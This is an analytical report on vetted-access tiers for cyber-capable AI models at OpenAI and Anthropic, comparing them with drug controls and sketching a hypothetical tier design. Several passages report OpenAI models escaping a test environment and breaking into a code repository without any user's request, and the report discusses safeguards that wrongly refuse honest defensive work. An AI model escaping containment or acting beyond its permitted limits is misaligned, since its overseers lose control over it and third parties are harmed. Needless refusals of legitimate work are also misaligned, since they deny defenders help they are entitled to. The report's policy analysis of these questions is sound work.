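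OpenAI announced its programme in February 2026 in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* and opened it to individuals from the start. Its most capable model for cyber work was then GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals went through automated identity checks, and a few organisations got more permissive models. In April OpenAI added higher tiers for people willing to prove that they worked in cyber defence. The highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused fewer legitimate requests and could analyse compiled software without its source code, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In June OpenAI released an improved GPT-5.5-Cyber to only about 30 partners, CyberMaterial reports.

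In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for more advanced work such as authorised attacks on systems. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as a model that finds exploitable flaws, develops fixes and stays within the limits that researchers set. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first, because of concern that it "could supercharge cyberattacks" in the wrong hands. UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating* adds that OpenAI planned to extend the model to all Daybreak Red customers within weeks. In late November those customers still needed separate approval to use it.

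### The tiers in force

The table draws on the guides that the companies publish for applicants, OpenAI's overview of Daybreak and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Who may apply | What the developer checks | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations, and adults on a paid plan | Identity, intended use and, for individuals, a physical security key | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some general models |
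| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | As Blue, with stronger verification and access controls | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and fewer refusals on more general models |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations | A separate approval and a verified security setup | GPT-6 Cyber |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan | Identity, type of work and login security | Mythos models, and fewer blocks on defensive work |
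| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Also evidence of security testing work, background checks and company-controlled devices | Authorised attacks on systems, and exploit development |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Also authority to test critical systems; the US government takes part in the review | Testing of systems such as power grids and flight software |

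OpenAI's reduced refusals stay off after approval until someone enables them. Anthropic's access turns on automatically for individuals and for organisations on its Team plan, but on its Enterprise plan and in its developer console, an administrator has to assign it to particular staff or projects. Anthropic advises customers to give the higher tiers only to people whose work needs them. Approval covers only cybersecurity, so Anthropic's safeguards on biological research, for example, stay in place in every tier.

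Both companies limit the work to systems the customer owns or has permission to test. Anthropic also forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion, election interference, physical damage and the mass destruction of data.

Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defenders on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on newer models such as GPT-6.2 Sol or on Astra, OpenAI's flagship. A hospital security team in the Blue tier therefore gets the same refusals as the public when it uses GPT-6.2 Sol or Astra. OpenAI says it is working to extend Astra's reduced refusals to Blue customers.

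### How a testing firm applies to Anthropic

A penetration testing firm breaks into its clients' systems with their permission and reports the weaknesses. To use Claude for this, it applies for Red Team Access:

1. An administrator of the firm's account submits the application, with the firm's legal name, address and registration number. The administrator also shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.
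2. The firm proves that it does this kind of work. A testing accreditation is enough, as is a recent official credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates and supply a recent report, contract or client reference.
3. The firm attests that it has certain security controls, including background checks on staff, limits on outgoing network traffic and logins that a fake website cannot capture.
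4. Anthropic reviews the application. It aims to take two weeks, though high demand has made reviews slower. Meanwhile the firm can use Defense Access if it qualifies.
5. Once approved, the firm can add only members of the testing team named in its application.
6. The firm applies again for permission to work for clients, because the first approval covers only its own systems. Its staff must run the model and review the results, and clients may receive only the finished work.

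The checks on identity and experience are fairly strong. Anthropic asks for evidence it can look up in public registries, and warns that a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile is usually not enough. Checking how a firm behaves is harder. Anthropic's software can keep a workspace inactive until the firm has changed certain login settings, but Anthropic mostly has to take the firm's word on background checks. It also cannot easily tell whether the owner of a system agreed to a particular test. Companies and government bodies with their own testing teams must promise that someone with authority approves each test in advance.

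Individuals face fewer checks but get less access. A freelance bug hunter can qualify for Defense Access with a photo ID, a description of the work and basic login security. Anthropic aims to answer in two days. The higher tier, which permits exploit development, is closed to individuals regardless of skill.

### Monitoring and loss of access

Anthropic requires nearly everyone in the programme to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. By default, its staff must also be able to review activity that its automated systems flag. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers store the data in cloud systems they control, which would help firms whose clients do not want details of their weaknesses on an AI company's servers.

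Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It can also remove access from an organisation that offers Claude to customers without approval. In Anthropic's developer console, an organisation that exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users automatically loses that access in every workspace until it is back under the limit. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic's guide describes no appeal to anyone outside the company.

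OpenAI publishes less about what it records and how customers lose access. Individuals who already had access had to meet new account security rules, including the physical key, by 1 October to keep it. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that GPT-6 Cyber checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour, and that OpenAI has added monitoring for rule-breaking. Customers can stop OpenAI from training models on their Daybreak data. OpenAI's guide tells customers to stay within their approved use but does not explain how the company investigates suspected violations or how customers could contest a suspension.

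### The US government's part

On 2 June 2026, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. IDM's *Anthropic Expands AI Cyber Defence Program to ANZ* explains that the order asks developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before a wider release, so officials can review security risks. The order states that it creates no mandatory licence, permit or approval process, a retreat from an earlier proposal that the industry had strongly opposed.

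The order covers models before release and sets no rules about who may use them afterwards. A pre-release review could help a developer decide whether a model needs a vetted tier, because officials may know about threats that the company does not. But a developer in a hurry can decline the review, and 30 days may be too short to discover what a new model can do.

The government has a more direct say over who gets access to Anthropic's Specialized Access tier, where it helps review every applicant. Anthropic sets no target time for these reviews. Its guide does not identify the agency or explain whether officials can veto an applicant, so a rejected organisation may not know whether the company or the government turned it down.

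The government is also a customer. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 had become available in the part of Amazon's cloud reserved for American government work. Public bodies must pass Anthropic's verification and meet additional conditions to use it there. Approved customers can also use it there for work covered by American arms export rules.

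### What the blocks stop in each tier

Anthropic tested how its safeguards differ between access tiers by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten multi-stage cyber challenges. The model tried each challenge five times in each setting, making 50 attempts per setting. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts, each at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and 34 attempts succeeded.

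That last result, 68 percent, is nearly the same as the 67.6 percent the model achieves with no safeguards, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). Anthropic says the test gives it confidence that it can share these capabilities safely. The test shows that the blocks loosen in the intended order. It also shows how much depends on vetting, because the filters would not slow an impostor in the Red Team tier on tasks like these, and Anthropic would have to catch that person by monitoring. The filters in that tier are meant to stop more extreme actions, such as deploying ransomware.

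The test does not measure false refusals, because all ten challenges involved operations that Defense Access is not meant to support. Blocking 46 of the 50 attempts was therefore largely the right outcome. To measure false refusals, Anthropic would need to give the model ordinary defensive tasks, such as analysing a piece of malware, and count how often the safeguards interrupted. Anthropic warns in its guide that approved users may still be blocked on permitted work, but gives no rate.

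### What vetted users have found

The most impressive figures come from Anthropic itself. Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic found about 5,500 more in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of these were rated critical or high severity. The company expects the true impact to be at least five times higher because it surveyed only some partners, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

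Only 33 of the roughly 200 organisations that had joined by June supplied the data. Multiplying their total by five or six assumes that the other partners found about as much on average, which is doubtful because partners with a lot to report may have been more willing to answer. ETV Bharat also notes that organisations sorted their findings in different ways, so the severity figures are less reliable than the total.

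Some individual results are easier to interpret. The contractor Booz Allen told Anthropic that one analyst used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job that would previously have taken a larger team several months. Booz Allen chose to share this success, but the example measures time saved, which matters more to a defender than the number of flaws.

Outside evidence supports the claim that partners found many more flaws than before. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counted publicly catalogued vulnerabilities at 21 organisations and found that they rose very sharply when Mythos Preview came out. The increase may be partly because free credits and a new tool gave partners good reason to search harder. Epoch AI considers it unclear how large a practical advance the model was.

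Finding flaws does not make anyone safer until someone fixes them. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports more than 9,300 patches released by October, or about 7 for every 100 vulnerabilities found. One patch can fix several flaws and the reports may be incomplete, so the share of flaws fixed could be higher. Still, the gap is large, and a list of tens of thousands of unfixed flaws would be very valuable to a thief. By May, an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) had already described verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the limit on progress. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the partners' work had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

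OpenAI's headline results for GPT-6 Cyber come from its own researchers, so they show what the model can do but not what vetted customers have done with it. The researchers found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and produced working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. Of the Linux vulnerabilities, 588 were new. The Vanguard USA cites a cost of $1.2 million for the work. If that covers only the Linux work, it comes to about $1,300 a flaw. Many criminal groups could afford that, which is a reason to restrict the model.

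News reports disagree about how many of these flaws software makers have fixed. The Vanguard USA, citing the trade publication CyberScoop, reports that all of them were patched. UA.News reports that Mozilla had begun to issue fixes for Firefox and that OpenAI had sent Linux developers data on 304 critical findings with proposed fixes. The UA.News account is more specific and more plausible so soon after the discoveries.

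### Admissions, refusals and misuse

Neither company's guide gives the number of applicants, rejections or later removals. OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak. Anthropic disclosed the approximate size of Glasswing but did not identify most of its members, and its guide gives no total for the new tiers. Without the number of rejections and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot estimate how often either programme turns away a legitimate defender.

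The public also has little information on misuse by vetted users. OpenAI reported in November that attempts to misuse its AI had increased, including by malicious hackers and by groups trying to copy its models by training on their outputs. As reported, the statement does not separate approved customers from other users. A company can count only the misuse it detects, so a low number could mean careful vetting or poor monitoring.

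Checking users' identities would not have prevented OpenAI's worst known incidents of the summer, because they did not depend on a malicious customer. According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test environment and broke into part of a major online repository of AI code. OpenAI has since trained GPT-6 Cyber in a simulation of the incident and says the model is better at staying within its permitted limits.

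### Complaints from excluded users

The most common complaint is that the safeguards block honest work. Many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models when OpenAI created the two Daybreak tiers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The Vanguard USA cites researchers who were still dissatisfied in November. They say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage because attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. This objection gets stronger as open-weight models catch up with the leading ones. Anthropic warned in June that other developers would probably release models comparable to Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, possibly without adequate safeguards. Once criminals can get help from such a model, refusing to help defenders with the same tasks protects very little.

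Anthropic's vetting has critics too. *Anthropic's Broken Cyber Verification Program*, an essay by Andre Boyle listed on PulseAugur, calls on the security community to speak up about the program.

In IT Brew's *Anthropic's Glasswing spreads its wings*, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said it was unclear how much the programme would benefit people with fewer resources. A small water company, for example, may get access and learn of hundreds of flaws but have nobody to fix them. Anthropic has since offered free scans to open-source projects and promised on-site engineers to defenders of critical infrastructure. Those offers address Ji's concern better than more usage credits would, but they are too new to judge.

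Organisations outside the United States depend on an American company for access and, for the highest tier, on the American government too. The Financial Times named 14 countries whose organisations joined Glasswing in June, including Australia, Japan, Germany and India. None was in Africa or Latin America, but Anthropic would not confirm the list, and organisations in more than 15 countries had joined. A foreign electricity company can apply for Defense Access, for which no American government review has been announced. If it wants to test its grid with the fewest restrictions, US officials will take part in the decision, and the company may have to reveal weaknesses in its country's infrastructure to make its case.

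Ji also asked whether OpenAI and Anthropic should choose the members of such partnerships and set the terms. Anthropic had itself suggested in April that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be the best home for large projects of this kind. In early December both companies were still running their own programmes.

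## Which drug controls carry over to AI models

Most drug controls have a rough counterpart in OpenAI's and Anthropic's access programmes, but few of these counterparts serve quite the same function.

| Drug control | Nearest AI counterpart | Does it do the same work? |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriber | Employer that vouches for its staff | Weakly, because the employer wants the access itself |
| Certified pharmacy | Hosted service | Yes, and the host keeps control after granting access |
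| Proof before dispensing | Classifier that screens each request | Partly, because it judges the request and not the user's right to make it |
| Registry | Usage log | Yes, but only within one company |
| Production quota | Rate limit | Weakly, because a single use can do great harm |
| Schedule | Capability threshold | Partly, because a model changes more than a molecule does |
| Scheduled assessment | Published review | Not yet, because developers choose what to publish |

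### Harm to people who never agreed to it

Most prescription drugs mainly endanger the person who takes them. That person also benefits, so medication guides, counselling and signed forms can help a patient make a sensible choice. When someone uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, the attacker benefits and the hospital's patients are harmed. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

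Scheduling and the rules against diversion are a closer precedent for AI models than ordinary prescriptions are. They are designed for products that some people want to abuse or resell, and they bind everyone who handles those products. Some prescription drugs also endanger third parties, as isotretinoin does when a patient becomes pregnant, but that patient normally wants to avoid the harm as much as her doctor does, while an attacker does not. Training courses and signed promises may prevent accidents by honest security testers, but they will do little against someone who plans to lie.

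Diversion also works differently with a hosted model than with a drug. The developer can cancel an account if a thief steals the customer's password, but nobody can recall an exploit that a vetted customer wrote with the model and passed on.

### An employer is not a doctor

A prescriber holds a state licence, examines the patient and can refuse. In the AI programmes, the closest equivalent is the employer, which names the staff who will use the model and promises that it has checked them. The employer knows better than the developer who works on its security team. But it wants access to the model, much as a pill mill wants the patient's fee, so it has little reason to turn down its own staff.

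The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, observes in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that doctors must work in their patients' best interest and that AI has no similar professional obligation. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) adds that lawsuits also constrain how approved drugs are used, and that the equivalent institutions for AI are at an early stage.

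The benefits of a licensed profession are easy to exaggerate. Licensed doctors prescribed fast-acting fentanyl to thousands of patients who lacked opioid tolerance, and for years the manufacturers removed no prescribers for it. A licence protects people when somebody checks the holder's work and can take the licence away. The bodies that accredit penetration testers could become a modest substitute if they investigated complaints and withdrew accreditation for misuse. They would have to protect the owners of the systems being tested, whereas a doctor's main duty is to the patient who asks for the drug.

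### What a host can see

A certified pharmacy checks a record before shipping a drug, but it can't see or control how the drug is used afterward. A developer that hosts its model can inspect every request and refuse one even after allowing earlier ones. This continuing control is the best reason to expect access controls to work better for AI than for drugs, but it depends on who runs the service. Carpenter and Ezell warn that companies that deploy someone else's model may lack the developer's expertise and its private information about the system.

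Inspecting a request can show what a user wants, but not whether the user is entitled to it. A classifier, software that sorts requests as they arrive, can detect that someone wants an exploit, but not whether the owner of the target system agreed to a test. A pharmacist dispensing isotretinoin must first have evidence about the patient, in the form of a confirmed negative pregnancy test. A closer equivalent for AI models would be a signed permission listing the systems to be tested, which the host would check before lifting a block. At present Anthropic relies mostly on customers' promises, which are no stronger than the reworded fentanyl form.

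iPLEDGE could hold up a patient for weeks, while a user whose request passes the classifier may notice no delay. A classifier burdens users mostly when it wrongly refuses their requests.

A usage log can provide more information than a drug registry. The iPLEDGE database recorded which contraceptives a patient said she would use, while a log records what the user actually did with the model. A log also identifies the user, unlike the fentanyl manufacturers' aggregate insurance data. But a person or software has to review the log. State prescription databases, for example, reduced signs of misuse only where doctors had to consult them.

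A log also covers only one company's customers. A user whom OpenAI bans can apply to Anthropic. AI developers could share a list of banned users, as the separate clozapine registries shared a list of patients who must not take the drug again. They would need a good appeals process, because a mistaken ban would shut an innocent user out of every company that used the list.

### Quotas and rate limits

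A production quota limits how much of a drug exists, and therefore how much anyone can divert. It works because the harm from pills grows with their number. A similar limit on the use of an AI model may be less effective, because a single successful attack may be enough to cause serious harm.

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two OpenAI models took control of a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run by the faster model, GPT-6.2 Astra, cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens, the small pieces of text developers use to measure usage. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had no human defenders, and a router error gave the models an easier start than AISI intended, so attacking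 a real company could cost much more. Even so, a usage limit low enough to prevent one such attack would also stop an honest tester from finishing a similar job.

Rate limits are more useful against people who try to copy a model by training another on its answers, because this takes many answers. Rate limits also reduce the damage from a stolen account, just as the cap on each Xyrem shipment reduces the damage from a stolen parcel.

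### Sorting models that can do almost anything

Drug scheduling applies to specific substances, such as hydrocodone, which has the same effect on the body today as it did in 1970. Customers can change an AI model, however, by retraining it or connecting it to other software that makes it more capable. Carpenter and Ezell point out that this makes it hard to define when a modified model counts as a new one, and hard to pool evidence about risk. Unlike reports from patients taking the same pill, reports from thousands of users of a modified model may describe many different products.

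Test scores can also understate what a model can do. AISI expects that better supporting software, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve on the results it published in December. A developer that restricts a model only after it passes a test for dangerous capabilities may therefore act too late.

Some rules use a simpler threshold, the amount of computing power used to train a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set it at 10^26 operations. The AI Now Institute noted in 2024 that this was just above the largest model then in use, and that risk depends heavily on where and how people use a model. Developers can tell in advance whether such a rule applies, but it may cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. The DEA's chemical definition of fentanyl-related substances has the same strengths and weaknesses. Capability tests are slower but measure danger more directly.

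A drug also has an indication, the use the FDA approved it for. The agency can restrict mifepristone as an abortion drug without restricting it as a treatment for Cushing's syndrome. A general-purpose model has no indication. AI Now Institute concludes that FDA-style rules fit finished applications better than the base models they are built on, because nobody can list all the uses of a base model in advance. It suggests financial regulation, which deals with risks that spread through a system, as a better guide for base models.

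This objection is strong against approving a whole model as safe, but weaker against restricting particular capabilities. Anthropic's approval for cybersecurity work leaves its safeguards on biological research in place, which in effect gives the model an indication, or approved use. The host can enforce that limit on each request, whereas the FDA had no such power over doctors who prescribed fast-acting fentanyl for pain unrelated to cancer.

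### Reviews without a deadline

A REMS sponsor must assess its programme by fixed dates, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves what to publish about their access programmes. AISI's published tests measure what models can do, not whether vetting keeps attackers out, so they do not replace such assessments.

A deadline would help only if missing it had consequences. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up research. The FDA has some informal leverage, because drug companies earn most from their newest products and will need its approval again. American AI developers don't need any agency's approval for their next model, so a regulator that wanted regular reports would need some other penalty. The reporting cycle would also have to be much shorter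 than for drugs, since both companies have rewritten their access rules within a year.

### Models that act without permission

Vetting is meant to stop people from misusing a model, but a model can also do harm that nobody asked for. No malicious customer was behind the July break-in by OpenAI's escaped models. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes the break-in as a complete attack that the AI carried out by itself.

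*Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute's study of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA, observes that the known paths to harm from medical products start when companies distribute them, and that the FDA can intervene at that point. An AI model, however, can cause harm during testing, before it has any outside users.

The DEA requires manufacturers of controlled drugs to register and have vaults before they sell anything. The closest equivalent for AI would be rules on how developers isolate and monitor their test systems. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for some development work, partly because thieves could steal a model even if its developer never releases it. Vetting customers can still help a little with autonomous models, since an approved customer can also lose control of one. The developer could ask applicants who will supervise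 the model and how they would stop it.

### How close open-weight models are

Restricting access to a model may seem pointless if anyone can download another that is nearly as good. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones in general capability by an average of four months since January. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months.

The gap in cybersecurity is somewhat wider. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from February on short tests of particular skills. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as a Claude model from the previous November. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because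 it rests on fewer tests. Barry's newer estimate, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with the closed frontier on Epoch AI's own cyber index. Because the two estimates use different tests, the higher figure does not show that the gap has widened.

A more worrying result comes from Vals, a company that evaluates AI models. It asked models to break into simulated corporate networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that an open-weight model from DeepSeek met 73 percent of the objectives, compared with 81 percent for GPT-6 Sol under OpenAI's restricted Daybreak programme. In the harder of two scenarios, where the models had to get from one company's network into another's, DeepSeek met 21 of 31 objectives and GPT-6 Sol met 27. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with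 GPT-6 Sol.

The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* concludes that access limits may work less well than developers had hoped. That is fair for the lower tier, because GPT-6 Sol is a general model that OpenAI lets refuse less often for Daybreak Blue customers. The test is weak evidence about GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI restricts much more tightly.

Closed models did better on a harder skill, exploit development. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the benchmark gives a model a known flaw and measures how well it can develop a complete exploit. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a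 wide margin. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block any of this work.

### What a delay is worth

Restricting access to an AI model for even six months can have a lasting benefit in cybersecurity, because defenders can use the time to patch flaws permanently. Temporary drug restrictions have no equivalent benefit, since keeping an opioid from someone for six months does not make that person immune to it. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders.

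Some evidence suggests that defenders use that time. A social media post reproduced by Mediafax summarises a paper on 13 large American firms that received Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Those firms disclosed about 120 percent more flaws than expected when compared with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not get the model. The gain was about 40 percent when they were compared with 26 large firms outside China. The lower figure is more believable because those 26 firms were probably more like the 13, though the way Anthropic chose the 13 could still explain part of the gain.

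Glasswing has found flaws much faster than they have been patched. If most are still open when attackers get an equally capable model, the delay will have achieved much less than one would expect from the number of flaws found.

By the time open-weight models catch up with one closed model, developers may already have a stronger one to restrict. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the network that its successors later succeeded on. AISI also warns that the lag it measured does not predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The open-weight objection therefore holds against permanently restricting any one capability, but not against temporarily restricting the newest ones.

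Developers should relax the restrictions on a tier once open-weight models can do the same work. After that, turning defenders away mainly pushes them towards those models, where the developer cannot see misuse. Rayan Krishnan, the head of Vals, already sees the low price of open-weight models as an advantage for companies that want to test their own systems.

The FDA can add restrictions to a drug already on sale, as it did with many opioids, but a developer cannot do the same with an open-weight model because it cannot undo the publication of the model's parameters.

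### The argument over an FDA for AI

Vetted access limits who may use a model. Much of the published debate is about whether a model should need government approval before anyone can use it. Carpenter and Ezell call this approval regulation. The regulator requires tests and can block the next step if the results are bad. They argue that this works for drugs because the product and its maker are easy to identify, the risks are measurable, and regulators can observe testing and detect unapproved sales.

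Advanced AI meets these conditions poorly. They consider the greatest obstacles to be enforcing the rules and the lack of established measures of catastrophic risk, but they do not conclude that approval is impossible. American drug law began in 1906 with powers over products already on the market, added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness in 1962. Vetted access could help AI regulation develop in the same gradual way, because regulators could use a host's logs to study real use before they had to decide which models to block.

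The Ada Lovelace Institute, which interviewed 20 experts, is more willing to act now. It recommends an approval gate for foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products rely on. Developers would have to demonstrate safety, and outside auditors would check the evidence. The institute acknowledges that high compliance costs could leave only large companies in the market. AI Now Institute takes no position on a new agency. It puts more emphasis on the FDA's power to make companies produce evidence, including evidence that a product works. For vetted access, that would mean asking developers to show that it makes defenders safer as well as keeping attackers out.

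The essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* opposes approval altogether. It responds to Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, who said the administration was considering allowing the release of advanced models only after they had been "proven safe", like drugs. The essay argues that FDA officials are too cautious because people blame them for a harmful drug but not for deaths that occur while a useful one is delayed. The agency approved the heart drug propranolol in 1968, three years after Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978.

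The history of clozapine supports this point about blame. The essay's comparison of timescales is less fair. It contrasts the 10 to 15 years needed to develop a drug with AI models that often last only 10 to 15 months, but the drug figure runs from discovery to registration, and much of that time goes to research rather than FDA review. A six-month review would still take up a large part of such a model's useful life.

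The essay also argues that requiring approval for tools that produce speech looks like prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it happens, which American courts rarely allow. The First Amendment limits governments, not private companies, so OpenAI and Anthropic can vet their own customers without raising this problem. A law requiring them to do so might raise it, as might a government veto over applicants.

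Compulsory reports could also be challenged in court. The AI Now Institute describes an argument that courts should be lenient towards laws that make companies disclose plain facts about their services, but the Supreme Court had not settled the matter when the institute wrote in 2024. That argument would make a duty to publish rejection rates easier to defend than a duty to get approval.

Even this essay calls it reasonable for cybersecurity defenders to get powerful new tools early. The critics therefore object mainly to government approval and have less reason to oppose temporary vetting by developers.

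### Vetting customers who are also rivals

Some applicants for vetted access compete with the developer that judges them. Anthropic included Google and Microsoft in Project Glasswing, so it does not shut out every rival. But a small firm that sells its own code-scanning software competes with Claude Security, and must ask Anthropic for access to the models that Claude Security uses. Anthropic could have a good reason to refuse, such as fearing that the firm will copy the model. Celgene also had a real worry about liability when it refused to sell samples of thalidomide to generic manufacturers. Without published reasons or an outside appeal, nobody else can tell whether a refusal protects the public or the developer's sales.

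An independent body could vet applicants instead. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that, across industries, outside evaluations have consistently been of higher quality than those done by a company or its business partners. This finding concerns checks on products, so it supports independent vetting of customers only by analogy. But the conflict of interest is similar, and an outside body would not lose sales by rejecting applicants.

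The independent body's decisions would need legal or contractual force. The FDA's safety letters did not make Celgene sell samples, and generic companies had little leverage until the CREATES Act let them sue. A developer should likewise have to accept any applicant the body clears, or give a reason that an outsider can review. If the concern is copying, a rate limit may address it without a refusal.

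The body's funding could create a new conflict of interest. If it earned money only from approvals, it would have an incentive to approve too readily, as a pill mill does. If developers funded it, they might gain influence over its decisions. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate that company fees fund 65 percent of the FDA's work, and objects that the agency has to account to those companies for how it spends the money. Applicants could instead pay a fixed fee whatever the outcome, with public money covering the fee for those who cannot afford it.

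AI Now Institute also warns that anyone who audits AI models may have to rent computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which sell AI products themselves. A body that only vets customers would largely avoid this problem, since it can check identities, contracts and references without running the models. It could also spare applicants from proving the same facts to several developers, but one wrong rejection could shut a legitimate defender out of all those developers' models.

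## Designing a vetted access tier: a worked example

The rarer attackers are among the applicants to a vetting scheme, the more legitimate defenders it shuts out for each attacker it stops. An invented example shows why. A developer has built a model that finds unknown software flaws and writes working exploits for them. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and wants a single vetted tier for these abilities. The numbers for this tier are assumptions, and results calculated from them are no more certain. Figures from real schemes come with their sources.

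### The harm, and what stays open to everyone

The harm is a break-in that the model made possible. It falls on the attacked system's owners and the people who depend on it, not on the user, so the tier needs no counselling or consent forms.

With the harm defined this narrowly, most uses of the model need no vetting. Anyone can ask it to explain a published flaw, check whether their software is affected or write a patch. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* illustrates a similar boundary with a request to build an exploit for a known flaw. GPT-5.5 refused an ordinary user, offering a scanner for vulnerable versions and rules for detecting attacks instead, but wrote the exploit for a vetted user. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, then in limited preview, ran the exploit against a live test server.

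The hypothetical tier lets vetted users use the model to write exploits and run them on systems whose owners agree. Help with stealing passwords or deploying malware stays blocked for everyone. Students can use a separate, weaker model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes making such teaching models as open as possible, with published parameters, because their limited capability is the safeguard.

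### Who vouches for a user

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) would rank defenders by how critical their systems are, how well they can use the model and how well they can secure it. Makers of operating systems would get almost unrestricted access, and smaller security firms less. This order makes sense for the first weeks, when reviewers are scarce, but as a permanent rule it would leave small organisations with the weakest tools.

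The hypothetical tier requires support from someone outside the applicant's organisation, because the employer wants the access. The supporter could be a body that accredits testers, a software maker that has credited the applicant with finding a flaw, or the owner of the system to be tested.

Companies that make DNA to order have a similar problem, since a few of their customers could use it to build a pathogen. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares four sets of guidance. All four call for companies to check every customer's identity, and to check the customer's legitimacy and intended use when an order contains a dangerous sequence.

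Honest customers can fail these checks. Researchers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal email addresses even when they work at well-established universities, and some highly reputable laboratories have no formal process for approving an order. The forms that Carter and her co-authors describe let an unfamiliar institution offer at least two other signs of legitimacy, such as legal registration or biosafety training. In the invented tier, freelancers can likewise offer any two of these: a credited discovery, a client contract, a recognised certificate and a software maker's reference.

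The tier does not ask applicants to describe their purpose. DNA companies told Carter and her co-authors that customers often just write "research purposes", and a liar can write something more convincing.

### Conditions the developer can check

*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* warns that a malicious customer may work inside a legitimate institution, where a reference will not expose him. The tier therefore has four conditions that apply after approval:

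1. Users log in with a physical security key, which makes stolen passwords useless.
2. Each person has a separate account, so the developer can tell who did what.
3. Before a test, the user uploads the owner's signed permission with a list of systems. The model's tools can connect only to those systems.
4. Users report new flaws to the software's maker within seven days (assumed), so that they do not build up a private stock.

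The third condition also makes false alarms easier to resolve. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* reports that many commenters on American DNA-screening guidance called expert review of false positives the greatest cost of screening. The updated guidance recommends that customers declare dangerous sequences and attach proof of legitimacy when they order. If a tester announces a test in advance, the reviewer likewise has most of the necessary information before an alarm goes off.

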